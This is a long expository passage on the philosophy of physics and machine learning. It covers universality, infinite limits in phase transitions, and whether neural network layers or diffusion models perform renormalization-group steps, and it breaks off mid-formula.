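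Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, gives examples of partial autonomy in physics. The Navier–Stokes equations have the same form for water and oil, but they require each fluid's viscosity, which depends on its molecules. The classical theory of dilute gases explains a great deal, but it gives the wrong heat capacities for some gases, and correcting them requires quantum mechanics. Critical phenomena provide another example. Fluids and magnets with the same equilibrium exponents can still differ in how quickly they return to equilibrium near the critical point, because they conserve different quantities.

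Woodward also regards autonomy and reduction as largely separate questions. If every psychological property corresponded to exactly one neural property, psychology would reduce to neuroscience, so by Fodor's standard it would not be autonomous. But psychologists would never need to consult a neuroscientist, because their own laws would already contain everything relevant. If instead psychological laws could not be formulated without constant reference to neurons, there would be no separate psychology to reduce, so both autonomy and reduction would fail.

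Multiple realizability does not guarantee autonomy either. Woodward imagines that our everyday psychology of beliefs and desires holds for human brains and for the silicon brains of Martians, but only when each is in a very special condition, and that the slightest change in wiring or chemistry makes the psychology fail. Two different systems then realize the same laws, but anyone using those laws would need to know both kinds of brain in detail to tell when the laws hold.

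A higher-level theory's autonomy also depends on the kind of lower-level change considered. Franklin (2018), in *Whence the Effectiveness of Effective Field Theories?*, distinguishes changes in the micro-state from changes in the micro-level laws, and attributes the success of effective theories in particle physics to their independence from the micro-state. Kadanoff's λ changes the laws. Universality answers Fodor's puzzle about different systems, but a useful theory of a single system does not need it. For example, someone can predict how one magnet will behave without knowing that other materials would behave the same way.

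### Is universality rare?

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, deny that multiple realizability is widespread, and so deny that it can justify the autonomy of the special sciences. One of their test cases is a set of experiments in which researchers rewired ferrets' brains so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, but Polger and Shapiro point out that they did worse on some fine visual tasks, so they did not have quite the same ability as normal ferrets. They add that the rewired cortex developed columns like those of normal visual cortex, so it may not be a different mechanism either.

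Woodward calls this a "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy, because it uses both differences and similarities as evidence against multiple realizability. Water and oil also differ in many ways, but the Navier–Stokes equations apply to both. We should ask whether the ferrets share a particular ability, such as telling two patterns apart, and then explain how a different piece of cortex can provide it. The similar columns are part of that explanation.

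Woodward adds that everyday life would be impossible if higher-level behavior were sensitive to every lower-level detail. Neurons fire irregularly, die and form new connections, while a person's habits and abilities stay much the same. This is good evidence that psychology has some autonomy, but it doesn't show which psychological theories are autonomous or which neural details they can leave out.

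### Beyond physics

Batterman and Rice think their account applies well outside physics, and *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* argues that scientists often explain patterns by finding a minimal model in the same universality class as the real systems. Casini and Dardashti, in *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*, consider computer models of financial markets, whose results can be insensitive to exactly how the simulated traders behave. They find the analogy with critical phenomena plausible for at least one model, which Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi based on a phase transition. But that insensitivity is a property of the models, and more simulations cannot settle whether real markets are equally insensitive.

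Woodward thinks it is naive to expect the explanations that work for fluids and solids to carry over directly to brains or economies. He suggests looking for structure at intermediate scales, such as patterns of connection and correlation. Before the recession that began in 2007, for example, lenders assumed that house prices and mortgage defaults in different parts of the United States would move independently. They were in fact correlated, so averaging over many mortgages gave much less protection than expected. Living things also differ from fluids because natural selection and learning favor structures that keep their behavior stable, so their autonomy may need another kind of explanation. Batterman and Woodward have both since discussed deep learning, where training might have a similar effect.

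No one has derived an RG flow for the real system in any of these fields. The weak point in extending the argument is therefore premise 3, which requires showing that the details do not matter. This can sometimes be done in a few lines of arithmetic, as in Fisher's sex-ratio argument. Where no derivation is available, researchers can change the details one at a time and see whether the behavior survives. This provides useful evidence, but only about the changes they try and the scales at which they try them.

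The magnet with zinc shows how misleading a small-scale test could be. The exponents of the pure magnet imply that the strength of weak random disorder grows by only about 13% each time the spacing doubles. After ten doublings, which increase the spacing about a thousandfold, it has grown by a factor of 3.4. Disorder that began at 1% of the strength needed to alter the behavior would still be below 4%, and an experimenter would probably call it irrelevant. It is relevant in the RG sense because it keeps growing, and it eventually changes the exponents in a large enough magnet close enough to its critical temperature.

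## Whether infinite limits block reduction

Batterman doubts reduction partly because the standard theory of phase transitions treats magnets and boiling water as if they had infinitely many particles, although any real sample has finitely many. If that theory gives the only good explanation of the transitions, then an accurate description of a real sample seems to lack something the explanation needs.

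### Why a finite system has no sharp transition

Physicists usually define a phase transition as a singularity, a point where a thermodynamic quantity or one of its derivatives jumps or becomes infinite. When water boils, its density drops abruptly. At a fluid's critical point, the density changes continuously, but the compressibility becomes infinite.

A finite system cannot have such a point. Its free energy is −kT ln Z, where the partition function Z is the sum of one term e^(−E/kT) for each micro-state. Each term is smooth, in the strong sense that a power series reproduces it exactly near any temperature above zero. A finite sum of such terms is also smooth, and so is its logarithm, because Z is always positive. An infinite sum need not be smooth, so Onsager found his transition in the *thermodynamic limit*, in which the number of particles and the volume grow without bound while the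 density stays fixed.

A magnet so cold that its N spins always point the same way shows what happens on the way to the limit. Only two micro-states matter, all up and all down. If x is the energy of one spin in an external field, divided by kT, then apart from a constant factor

Z = e^(Nx) + e^(−Nx),

and the average magnetization per spin is tanh(Nx). With 100 spins, it rises from −0.76 at x = −0.01 to 0.76 at x = 0.01. With 10²⁰ spins, the same rise takes place between −10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²⁰. The curve is smooth for every finite N, and only the limiting curve jumps from −1 to 1.

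C. N. Yang and T. D. Lee found a way to detect the approaching singularity at finite N. Z is never zero for a real field, but it is zero for some complex values of x, and in this example the nearest is π/(2N) away from x = 0. As N grows, the zeros approach the real axis, but they reach it only in the limit. Menon and Callender describe the corresponding theorem for the Ising model in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*.

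### The argument from the limit

Batterman argued in 2005 that thermodynamics is "correct to characterize phase transitions as real physical discontinuities" (quoted in Menon and Callender). If he is right, the statistical mechanics of finite systems cannot describe what happens when water boils.

Batterman's later argument is about explanation. *Taking Reductionism to the Limit* (Saatsi and Reutlinger, 2017) quotes him as accepting in 2011 that the micro-level theory correctly describes what fluids consist of. But the RG explanation of universality relies on a fixed point with an infinite correlation length, which no finite sample can have. He concludes that the explanation makes an "ineliminable appeal" to the thermodynamic limit, and that the theory of finite systems cannot provide this explanation.

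The philosopher Margaret Morrison goes further and treats the irreducibility as a fact about the world as well as about explanation. She grants that a finite system can be near a fixed point, but considers the finite system's behavior largely irrelevant because the fixed point requires the infinite limit.

### Novel behavior before the limit

Butterfield accepts that the behavior in the limit is new but denies that this counts against reduction. One can deduce the behavior from the micro-level theory by letting N go to infinity, and a weaker version of it already exists at finite N. A boiling kettle has finitely many particles, so it shows only the weaker version. On this view the limit is a convenience, because the curve for 10²⁰ spins is so steep that no instrument could distinguish it from a jump.

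Menon and Callender adapt an example of Butterfield's to explain why the limit still looks mysterious. If we record only whether the magnetization curve has a jump, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, we get 0 for every finite number of spins and 1 in the limit. This makes the jump seem to appear suddenly, but plotting the curve itself shows that it steepens as the number of spins grows.

Batterman answers that the phases differ in kind, so the change between them must be a real discontinuity. But two very different states can still have a continuous path between them. A vapour compressed slightly past the point where liquid becomes the more stable phase stays a vapour until random fluctuations produce droplets. Small droplets shrink because forming their surfaces takes energy, while a droplet above a critical size grows until liquid replaces the vapour. Menon and Callender point out that simulated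 Ising magnets with finitely many spins go through the same process when the field reverses.

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, adds that establishing a true discontinuity in a real substance would refute the atomic theory of matter. Norton also quotes Michael Fisher's report that experiments on deliberately small samples show rounded transitions, which is evidence against such discontinuities.

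The definition of a phase transition is open to question. Stars have no well-defined thermodynamic limit, because gravity acts between all their parts. Tiny clusters of sodium atoms also lack one, yet they change from solid-like to liquid-like, and physicists want to call this a phase transition. Menon and Callender discuss definitions that cover these cases. One defines a phase transition by a range of energies in which adding energy lowers the temperature, which can happen in a finite system. None of the definitions, whether for finite or infinite systems, covers exactly the changes that count as phase transitions in thermodynamics.

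### How far a real sample is from infinity

One can estimate how closely a finite sample imitates a singularity. Near a critical point the correlation length, in units of the atomic spacing, is roughly τ^(−ν), where τ is the relative distance from the critical temperature. In a sample L atoms wide, the growth has to stop when the correlation length reaches L. Setting τ^(−ν) equal to L gives the range of relative temperature over which the transition is smeared:

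τ ≈ L^(−1/ν).

A factor of order one in front depends on the shape of the sample and on what happens at its surface.

| Width in atoms, L | Smearing in two dimensions (ν = 1) | Smearing in three dimensions (ν = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| 50 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

Doubling L halves the smearing in two dimensions and cuts it to a third in three dimensions. The last row corresponds to a solid cube about a centimetre wide, with some 10²³ atoms. For carbon dioxide, whose critical temperature is 304 K, a sample with the same number of molecules along each side would have a transition smeared over about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a degree. In a real measurement, impurities and the weight of the fluid blur the transition far more.

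Quantities that diverge in an infinite system also stay finite in a real one. The response to a small field grows as τ^(−γ), so it peaks at roughly L^(γ/ν), which for the centimetre cube is about 10¹⁵ times its value far from the transition. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* proposes to call such behavior an "incipient singularity", and to judge whether a system is large by checking that systems of increasing size converge on the infinite case. By that standard the cube is large but a ten-atom array is not.

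### Limit properties and limit systems

Norton thinks that much of the dispute comes from confusing two uses of a limit. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the system being studied. An *idealization* is a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties give such a description. Letting the number of parts, N, go to infinity in a formula yields an approximation, but it yields an idealization only if a system with infinitely many parts exists, at least mathematically, and has the properties the formula predicts.

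An infinite system's properties may differ from the limits that the properties of finite systems approach. As a cylinder of radius 1 with a hemisphere on each end grows longer without limit, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. A sphere of radius 1 stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid also approaches the infinite cylinder in shape, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. Using the infinite cylinder's ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give an answer about 15% too low.

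Infinite physical systems can have more serious problems. In a finite row of masses joined by springs, masses at rest stay at rest. Norton shows that in an infinite row they can start moving without a cause, because a disturbance can arrive "from infinity". Energy is then not conserved. Physicists exclude such solutions by adding conditions chosen to make the infinite system behave like the finite ones.

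Norton argues that the RG uses only approximations. An RG step reduces the number of parts by a fixed factor and requires the old and new partition functions to be equal. For infinitely many parts, both would be zero or infinite, so the requirement would constrain nothing. The steps therefore relate finite systems, and Norton calls the fixed points "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties".

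This goes a little too far, since one can also define a renormalization step by matching correlations. For an infinite Ising chain, this gives the rule tanh K′ = (tanh K)². But the rule is also exact for a finite chain with free ends, so the infinite chain doesn't support the anti-reductionist's argument here.

Norton's *Infinite Idealizations* also describes a confusion between two meanings of "level". The word can distinguish molecular from thermodynamic descriptions, or systems with few components from systems with many. A theory of 10²³ molecules is still a molecular theory, so showing that a handful of molecules cannot boil does not show that molecular theory cannot explain boiling.

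Saatsi and Reutlinger accept Norton's distinction but find his reply incomplete. Norton describes the RG explanation as a deduction from laws and particular conditions. On the traditional account, these must be true or nearly true. Removing a false assumption normally improves such an explanation, as when one adds friction to the calculation of a falling body. But removing the fixed point does not improve the explanation of universality, and calling the fixed point a peg does not show why the explanation needs it.

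### Explaining universality in finite systems

Batterman's case is therefore strongest on why different systems agree. One could follow the renormalization flows of several finite magnets and fluids and find that they end up close together, but he thinks this only shows the agreement again without explaining it.

Menon and Callender reply that a reductionist may use the whole space of possible systems, including infinite ones, without treating any actual magnet as infinite. The fixed point is a feature of that space, and the theory of finite-size effects shows how near to it a particular magnet comes. In the centimetre cube, for example, one can double the spacing about 25 times before a single block fills the sample. With the exponents given earlier for the three-dimensional Ising model, the irrelevant change that fades most slowly has by then shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of its original size.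 Two samples that differed only in irrelevant ways have therefore become almost identical. In a sample 100 atoms wide, about 2% of the original difference would remain.

Saatsi and Reutlinger concede for the sake of argument that nobody can explain universality without fixed points. They hold that explaining something means showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. The RG shows how the exponents would change if a system had a different dimension, a different symmetry or longer-range interactions. Physicists need fixed points to work this out, as they need other mathematics, but using them does not commit physicists to the claim that fixed points exist in the magnet. This is a better reply to Morrison than to Batterman, because Batterman never claimed that magnets contain anything besides their atoms.

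Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, challenges the claim about explanation. The RG can discard detail at a critical point because the system is self-similar, or scale-invariant. Power laws are scale-invariant because a quantity that follows one changes by the same factor whenever the distance quadruples, whether from 1 to 4 or from 100 to 400. An exponential changes by very different factors in those two cases. Batterman and Morrison treat the system's scale invariance as impossible to derive from lower-level physics, but Franklin tries to derive it, separately for fluids and magnets.

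In a fluid below its critical temperature, turning liquid into vapour takes energy, called the latent heat. At the critical point the latent heat is zero and the compressibility is very large, so bubbles can grow to any size, and they scatter so much light that a clear fluid can turn milky. In a cold magnet, a patch of reversed spins takes energy to form and soon disappears, but at the critical point patches of all sizes persist. This pattern holds only between the size of an atom and the size of the sample. Franklin calls it effective scale invariance, and regards perfect scale invariance as an approximation that makes the mathematics easier.

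Franklin admits that the argument is qualitative. Part of it compares the energy of the atoms with the cost of breaking their alignment, and this comparison is only a rough guide. In the Ising model on a square lattice, kT is 2.27J at the critical point, while reversing one spin among four aligned neighbours costs 8J. What matters is that the boundary of a patch can take many shapes, and the entropy of those shapes offsets its energy. Onsager's solution gives the net cost per unit length of a straight boundary as

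2J + kT ln tanh(J/kT),

which falls to zero exactly at the critical temperature. For this model at least, one can trace the large patches to the spins and their interactions, with a small correction for finite size.

The bubbles and the patches have different causes, so Batterman can still ask why they lead to the same exponents. Franklin answers that the systems must share features such as dimension and symmetry, but that their other details may become irrelevant through different mechanisms. Franklin also keeps the RG explanation, because it is simpler than an account based on bubbles, applies to more systems, and is the only method that predicts which systems will have the same exponents. The lower-level account explains why the method works and when it fails, for example as the temperature moves away from the critical point and the large bubbles disappear.

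### Autonomy without irreducibility

None of these critics disputes Batterman's claim that most micro-level detail makes no difference. They dispute only his inference from it to irreducibility. Butterfield defines emergent behavior as novel and robust, meaning that it stays the same under different assumptions about the parts. He argues that such behavior can often be deduced from a theory of the parts. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, say the same about universality, which they, like Batterman, identify with multiple realizability. Crowther (2014), in *Appearing Out of Nowhere*, similarly defines emergence by novelty and autonomy and leaves open whether a reduction exists.

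Anyone who treats an infinite limit as an approximation to a finite system, rather than as essential, has to estimate the error, which can be large. The infinite Ising chain, for example, has no ordered phase above zero temperature. But in a chain of 1,000 spins with K = 5, each neighbouring pair disagrees with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, so the chance that all the spins point the same way is 96%. The result for the infinite chain is misleading here because the correlation length is much longer than the chain. A thousand spins are enough for the infinite chain to be a good approximation at K = 1, but not at K = 5. Theorists who let the layers of a neural network become infinitely wide likewise have to find out how wide real layers must be for the approximation to hold.

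## Whether network layers perform renormalization

The oldest proposal for applying the RG to neural networks treats each layer as one RG step. An image enters a network as thousands of pixels, and the last layer may contain a single neuron for "cat". The layers in between discard most of the detail in stages, as RG steps do. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) turned this resemblance into a mathematical claim about one type of network.

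### Two energy functions

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Every unit is +1 or −1. Weights connect each visible unit to each hidden one, and units in the same layer have no connections. The energy is

E(v, h) = Σ b_j h_j + Σ v_i w_ij h_j + Σ c_i v_i,

where the w's are the weights and the b's and c's are biases. Each combination of visible and hidden values has a probability proportional to e^(−E). Training adjusts the weights and biases until the visible values have nearly the same probabilities as in the data, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of the difference. To build a deep network, one trains a first RBM, uses its hidden values as the data for a second, and so on. Many researchers built deep networks this way in the late 2000s, but today's language models do not use RBMs.

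Kadanoff's variational RG also introduces hidden spins. Let H(v) be a magnet's energy divided by kT. A function T(v, h) couples the magnet's spins to a smaller number of new ones, and summing over the old spins gives the new energy function H′:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v, h) − H(v)).

In the block-spin method, for example, e^T is 1 if every hidden spin agrees with the majority of its block, and 0 otherwise. The exact calculation is usually too hard, so one chooses a simple form for T and adjusts its parameters to change the free energy as little as possible.

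Mehta and Schwab connect the two methods by setting

T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h),

where H now describes the data. The sum above becomes Σ_v e^(−E), so H′ is the energy function of the RBM's own hidden units. For an exact RG step, T must also satisfy the *trace condition*, which requires that Σ_h e^(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v. If one sets the zero point of the energy suitably, this sum equals the RBM's probability for v divided by the probability of v in the data. The match is therefore exact when the RBM reproduces the data perfectly. Real RBMs don't, and then the two methods make different approximations, since one minimizes an error in the free energy and the other a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

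Mehta and Schwab built one network for the Ising chain by hand, choosing the weights so that its layers follow the decimation rule tanh K′ = (tanh K)² exactly. Layers can therefore perform RG steps if they are given the right weights. To see what training does, they trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples of a 40 × 40 Ising model at K = 0.408, about 8% above the critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of the lattice. The patches were about the same size within a layer and grew from one layer to the next. Reconstructions from the 25 top units reproduced the large features of individual samples.

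The patches are a real finding, since nobody had told the network which spins were neighbours, but one would expect them even without the RG. Mehta and Schwab added a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and set it high enough to prevent hidden units from connecting to everything below them. A unit connected to only a few spins captures the most information when those spins vary together, and in a magnet the spins that vary together are neighbours. Measuring the couplings among the hidden units would have been a stronger test. At K = 0.408 the correlation length is about 7.5 spacings, and three doublings of the spacing reduce it to just under one, so block spins at the top level would be only weakly correlated. Pictures of patches can't show whether the network's top units are also weakly correlated.

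### The exchange with Lin and Tegmark

Henry Lin and Max Tegmark objected in 2016 that keeping the free energy unchanged does not preserve the probabilities of the micro-states, and constructed a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed with the general point but said they had never claimed otherwise. Lin and Tegmark's counterexample violates the trace condition, which is much stronger than the requirement that the free energy stay unchanged.

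The two conditions differ even for a single spin. Suppose +1 and −1 are equally likely, with H = 0 for both, so Z = 2. If Σ_h e^T is 1.5 for +1 and 0.5 for −1, the total is still 2 and the free energy is unchanged, but the spin is now +1 three quarters of the time. The trace condition rules this out because it applies to each value separately. Schwab and Mehta also admitted that a misprint in their first paper may have caused the confusion by presenting the two conditions as equivalent.

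They won this argument, but declined to comment on the other claims about the RG. The published version, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), contains a more serious objection. An RG step requires deciding beforehand which features matter, and physicists choose large-scale ones. To predict whether Alice will burn her finger in a liquid, one can discard nearly everything about the molecules except the temperature, but the discarded detail might be essential for another question. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the RG to supervised learning, in which the training data specify what to predict, rather than to the unsupervised learning of an RBM.

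### What a perfect fit leaves open

The trace condition doesn't supply the missing decision. If an RBM fits its data perfectly and we add a hidden unit with no connections, which is +1 or −1 at random, the fit is still perfect and the trace condition still holds, although the new unit carries no information about the data. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019) give a general version of this argument in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* They construct a distribution that satisfies the mapping's equations but has no correlation between hidden and visible units, so it wouldn't count as coarse-graining. They conclude that the mapping shows only that some aspects of RBM learning are consistent with the RG.

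*Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group* (2020) finds a different fault, namely that the mapping from variational RG to training doesn't satisfy the trace condition. It instead uses an RBM-like formula for the probability of the new spins given the old ones. These probabilities add up to 1 by construction, so the condition always holds. With suitable weights, the formula gives the majority rule. The paper uses the RBM to carry out the RG, so the RBM's parameters have to suit that purpose.

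Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, show that ordinary training can miss the variables that matter at large scales. Their test case is the dimer model, in which short rods cover a lattice so that every site belongs to exactly one rod. The important large-scale variables are averages over many rods that behave like an electric field. Koch-Janusz and Ringel added pairs of spins that fluctuate together but don't influence the rods or other pairs. With few hidden units, a standard RBM learned the pairs and ignored the rods. With more units it also learned patterns of rods, but in most of these the electric field cancels out.

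The RBM was trained to fit its data, and learning a pair of spins that always agree improves the fit, since a model that treats them as independent uses one extra bit per sample. But an RG step should drop the pair, because it carries no information about the rest of the system.

### Adding the missing objective

Koch-Janusz and Ringel therefore replaced the objective. They take a small block of the lattice, leave a buffer zone around it, and call the spins beyond the buffer the environment. The hidden units are computed from the block, and training maximizes their *mutual information* with the environment,

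I = Σ P(h, e) log [P(h, e) / (P(h)P(e))],

where h stands for the hidden values and e for the environment. This is zero if the two are independent. An isolated pair of spins therefore earns nothing, however regular its behavior.

On the dimer model, the new network gave the noisy pairs zero weight and found the electric fields. On the two-dimensional Ising model, a single hidden unit weighted the four spins in a block equally, which is Kadanoff's block spin. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then repeated the coarse-graining up to four times on a 128 × 128 lattice. Systems that started below the critical temperature became colder and those that started above it became hotter, as the RG predicts. The flow gave the critical temperature to within 1% and ν = 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

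Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network is the clearest case of a neural network performing renormalization, and it succeeds because its objective rewards large-scale information. They disagree with both sides of the earlier dispute, since whether a network performs RG steps depends on its objective as well as its architecture. Their objective also requires knowing which spins are far away.

### Measuring the flow in ordinary RBMs

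Other experiments tested how samples change when a trained RBM is applied to them repeatedly. Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, trained RBMs on 10 × 10 Ising samples without temperature labels. They then repeatedly computed hidden values from a sample and a new sample from those values, using a second network to estimate each new sample's temperature. Under the RG, temperatures above the critical value of 2.27 should rise and those below it should fall.

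| Temperatures in the training data | Hidden units | Where the flow leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 16 to 100 | The critical temperature |
| 0 to 6 | 225 or 400 | Past the critical temperature, then ever higher |
| 4 to 6 | 64 or 225 | High temperatures |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | Low temperatures |

The flow in the first row runs in the opposite direction to the RG flow. It still reached the critical temperature when Iso and colleagues left out the training samples closest to that temperature. They suggest that critical samples attract the flow because these samples contain clusters of all sizes and so combine the features of every temperature. The other rows show that where the flow ends depends on the training data and the number of hidden units, whereas an RG flow depends on the magnet and the coarse-graining rule.

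*Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* casts further doubt on the connection. In a fixed magnetic field, where the Ising model has no phase transition, its RBM flows went to the point of greatest specific heat rather than to a fixed point of the RG. Without a field, the specific heat also peaks at the critical point. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models* (2020) questions the thermometer as well, arguing that a neural network trained to measure temperatures does not accurately test whether an RBM has learned scale invariance.

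De Mello Koch and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring correlations. At the critical point, the correlation between two spins falls as distance to the power −1/4, so it drops by only 16% when the distance doubles. They also measured correlations of a second quantity, each spin multiplied by the sum of its neighbours. These drop by 75% over the same doubling and so reveal structure at shorter distances. The RBM's repeated reconstructions reproduced the slow decay but not the fast one, which means it had learned the large-scale pattern of a critical magnet without its finer structure. The lattice was large enough for the test, since ordinary simulations on the same 10 × 10 grid gave nearly the right decay for both quantities.

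Repeated reconstruction uses a single RBM and never reduces the number of spins, so these results provide little evidence about successive layers. De Mello Koch and colleagues trained a stack with 1,024, 256 and 64 units on critical Ising samples and compared it with two steps of block averaging. In both, each coarse unit was correlated with a local patch of the original lattice, and the patches had similar profiles. However, the RBM's correlations had an offset that the researchers could not explain, and on a larger lattice some hidden units were correlated with several separate patches. The result strengthens Mehta and Schwab's evidence that trained layers can resemble block spins, but it comes from the same kind of data, in which nearby spins are similar.

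### A theorem about the Ising chain

Gong and Xia (2022), in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, claim to prove that training a deep network is equivalent to the RG. Their network receives samples of an Ising chain with coupling J. They define a coupling J_t for its M outputs u_j at training time t by requiring

Z(J) = e^(Ng(t)) × the average of Σ_x e^(J_t Σ u_j u_(j+1)),

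where the inner sum runs over neighbouring outputs, the sum over x covers all states of the N input spins, and the average is over the random course of training. The theorem states that for some smooth function g, J_t tends to 0, the fixed point of the Ising chain.

The proof assumes that the best values of all the weights are zero. Every output is then ½ whatever the input, so the fully trained network has discarded everything, including any large-scale features. The limit of J_t follows by putting u_j = ½ into the definition:

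J_∞ = (4/M)[ln Z(J) − N ln 2 − N g(∞)].

Gong and Xia choose g so that the bracket vanishes. If g is kept at zero throughout, a long chain with J = 1 and as many outputs as inputs gives J_∞ = 1.74. The agreement with the RG thus comes from the choice of g. The theorem is also about training time, not depth, so even a stronger version would not show that each layer performs an RG step.

### Noise level as a scale in diffusion models

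Recent work has found a closer connection between renormalization and diffusion models, which generate images and other data. During training, more and more random noise is added to real examples, and a network learns to reverse the process. The model then generates new examples by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it.

Adding noise blurs the probability distribution of the data. If the distribution at noise level t is written as p_t = e^(−U_t), then U_t acts as an energy function. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that U_t obeys a simple version of an exact RG equation that Joseph Polchinski derived for particle theory. The network learns the slope of U_t, which gives the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. The correspondence is a mathematical identity and needs no assumption about what the network's layers do.

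Ordinary diffusion adds equal noise at every wavelength. If the long waves in a set of images have a variance of 100 and the short ones a variance of 1, noise with a variance of 10 hides the short waves and leaves the long ones visible. Fine detail therefore disappears first, but only because the short waves in the data have less variance. In *Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows*, Masuki and Ashida (2025) build in this order by making the noise depend on wavelength, so that generation runs from coarse structure to fine. *Learning cosmic web environments with diffusion models* (2026) applies their method to maps of the density of matter in the universe. The average strength of the fluctuations in the generated maps was within about 2% of the true value at every scale.

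Good results don't show that the RG caused them. Masuki and Ashida note that all schedules with equal noise at every wavelength are mathematically equivalent in the limit of infinitely small steps, yet perform very differently in practice. The method in *Everything at Every Scale* (2026) also removes fine detail first, but the paper describes the RG as an analogy and does not claim an exact transformation.

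These diffusion models carry out the RG's coarse-graining by adding noise that people design. The network typically runs all its layers at every noise level, so a diffusion model could follow an RG flow perfectly without any one layer corresponding to an RG step.

### Depth and the requirements of the RG

Depth most closely resembles physical scale in convolutional networks, where each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below, so neurons in later layers cover larger parts of an image. In a language model, however, even the first layer can combine words from opposite ends of a text. A task may also require the network to keep fine detail that block averaging would remove, such as hairline cracks in photographs of concrete.

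Koch-Janusz and Ringel point out that one can formally write down a new energy function for any choice of hidden variables. The RG requires the interactions in this function to stay local, but training an RBM to fit data does nothing to ensure that.

Rescaling should return a description of the same form, but each trained layer has its own weights. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that layers often have more units than the ones below them. They also warn that physicists usually apply the renormalization group to systems with many symmetries, while the data in deep learning often have limited structure.

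Without a common form, there are no couplings to follow from layer to layer, so there is no fixed point to look for. The equation that Song and colleagues fitted to language models does not solve this problem, because it involves neither removing detail nor rescaling. An alternative is to keep the renormalization group but replace depth with another scale, such as how easily a network learns each pattern in the data.

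## Renormalizing what wide networks learn

Ease of learning can serve as the scale only if we can calculate it, which we can for very wide networks. Physicists have built the most developed mathematical version of the RG for neural networks on this calculation. They coarse-grain the function that a trained network computes, meaning its output for every input, without using the order of the layers.

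### From random weights to a Gaussian process

In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and random weights, the output on any one input is a sum of N random contributions. These contributions are independent, so for large N the output approximately follows a bell curve. Excess kurtosis measures how far a symmetric distribution is from a bell curve. If the neurons are linear and the weights follow bell curves, the output's excess kurtosis is 6/N, or 0.6 for 10 neurons and 0.006 for 1,000.

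Outputs on different inputs come from the same weights, so they are correlated. In the *infinite-width limit*, where N grows without bound, the outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is a *Gaussian process*. If its average is zero, the kernel K(x, x′) specifies it completely. The kernel is the average of f(x)f(x′) over the random weights, and it measures how similarly the network treats x and x′. Many deep architectures have the same kind of limit. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra neurons add parameters but make the distribution over functions simpler. In the limit, the kernel contains everything about the weights that affects this distribution, and the mathematics of large sums justifies leaving out their other details.

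For training, the theory assumes gradient descent with two additions, a pull on the weights towards zero and random noise of strength κ. After long enough, the probability of a set of weights θ is proportional to

e^(−L(θ)/κ − |θ|²/2g),

where L is half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples and g sets the size of the untrained weights. This is a canonical ensemble with the loss as its energy and κ in place of kT. The theory therefore describes a population of trained networks and predicts averages over it.

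### Eigenmodes and the learning filter

The kernel's eigenmodes are patterns φ_k(x) over the data. Averaging K(x, x′)φ_k(x′) over all inputs x′ gives the same pattern multiplied by its eigenvalue λ_k. The network's output is a sum of these patterns with coefficients f_k, and the target function is a sum of them with coefficients y_k. Across untrained networks, f_k has mean zero and variance λ_k, so patterns with large eigenvalues tend to be strong in the output even before training.

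After training on P examples, the probability of f_k is approximately proportional to

exp(−f_k²/2λ_k − P(f_k − y_k)²/2κ).

The first term favours zero and the second favours the target. The most probable value, which is also the average, lies in between:

f_k = λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P) × y_k.

This fraction acts as a filter. The table shows it for λ_k = k⁻², first with κ/P = 10⁻⁴ and then with four times as many examples.

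| Mode k | λ_k | Fraction learned | With four times the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1% | 4% |

The network learns modes whose eigenvalue is well above κ/P and does not learn those well below it. (A sentence under the formula in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* reverses these two cases, but the rest of the paper has them right.) The eigenvalues thus order the modes as distance orders the structure of a magnet, and the hard-to-learn modes correspond to the fine detail.

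### Removing the modes a network cannot learn

Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, used this order to decide what an RG step should remove. They start from the observation that the simple filter is exact only when the noise is strong. In a finite random sample, patterns that are unrelated over the whole data can look alike, so the modes the network fails to learn interfere with the ones it can learn.

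Howard, Jefferson and colleagues remove the unlearnable modes in thin layers, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and calculate the effect on those that remain. If the patterns behave like independent Gaussian variables, the whole effect is to replace κ by

κ + c,

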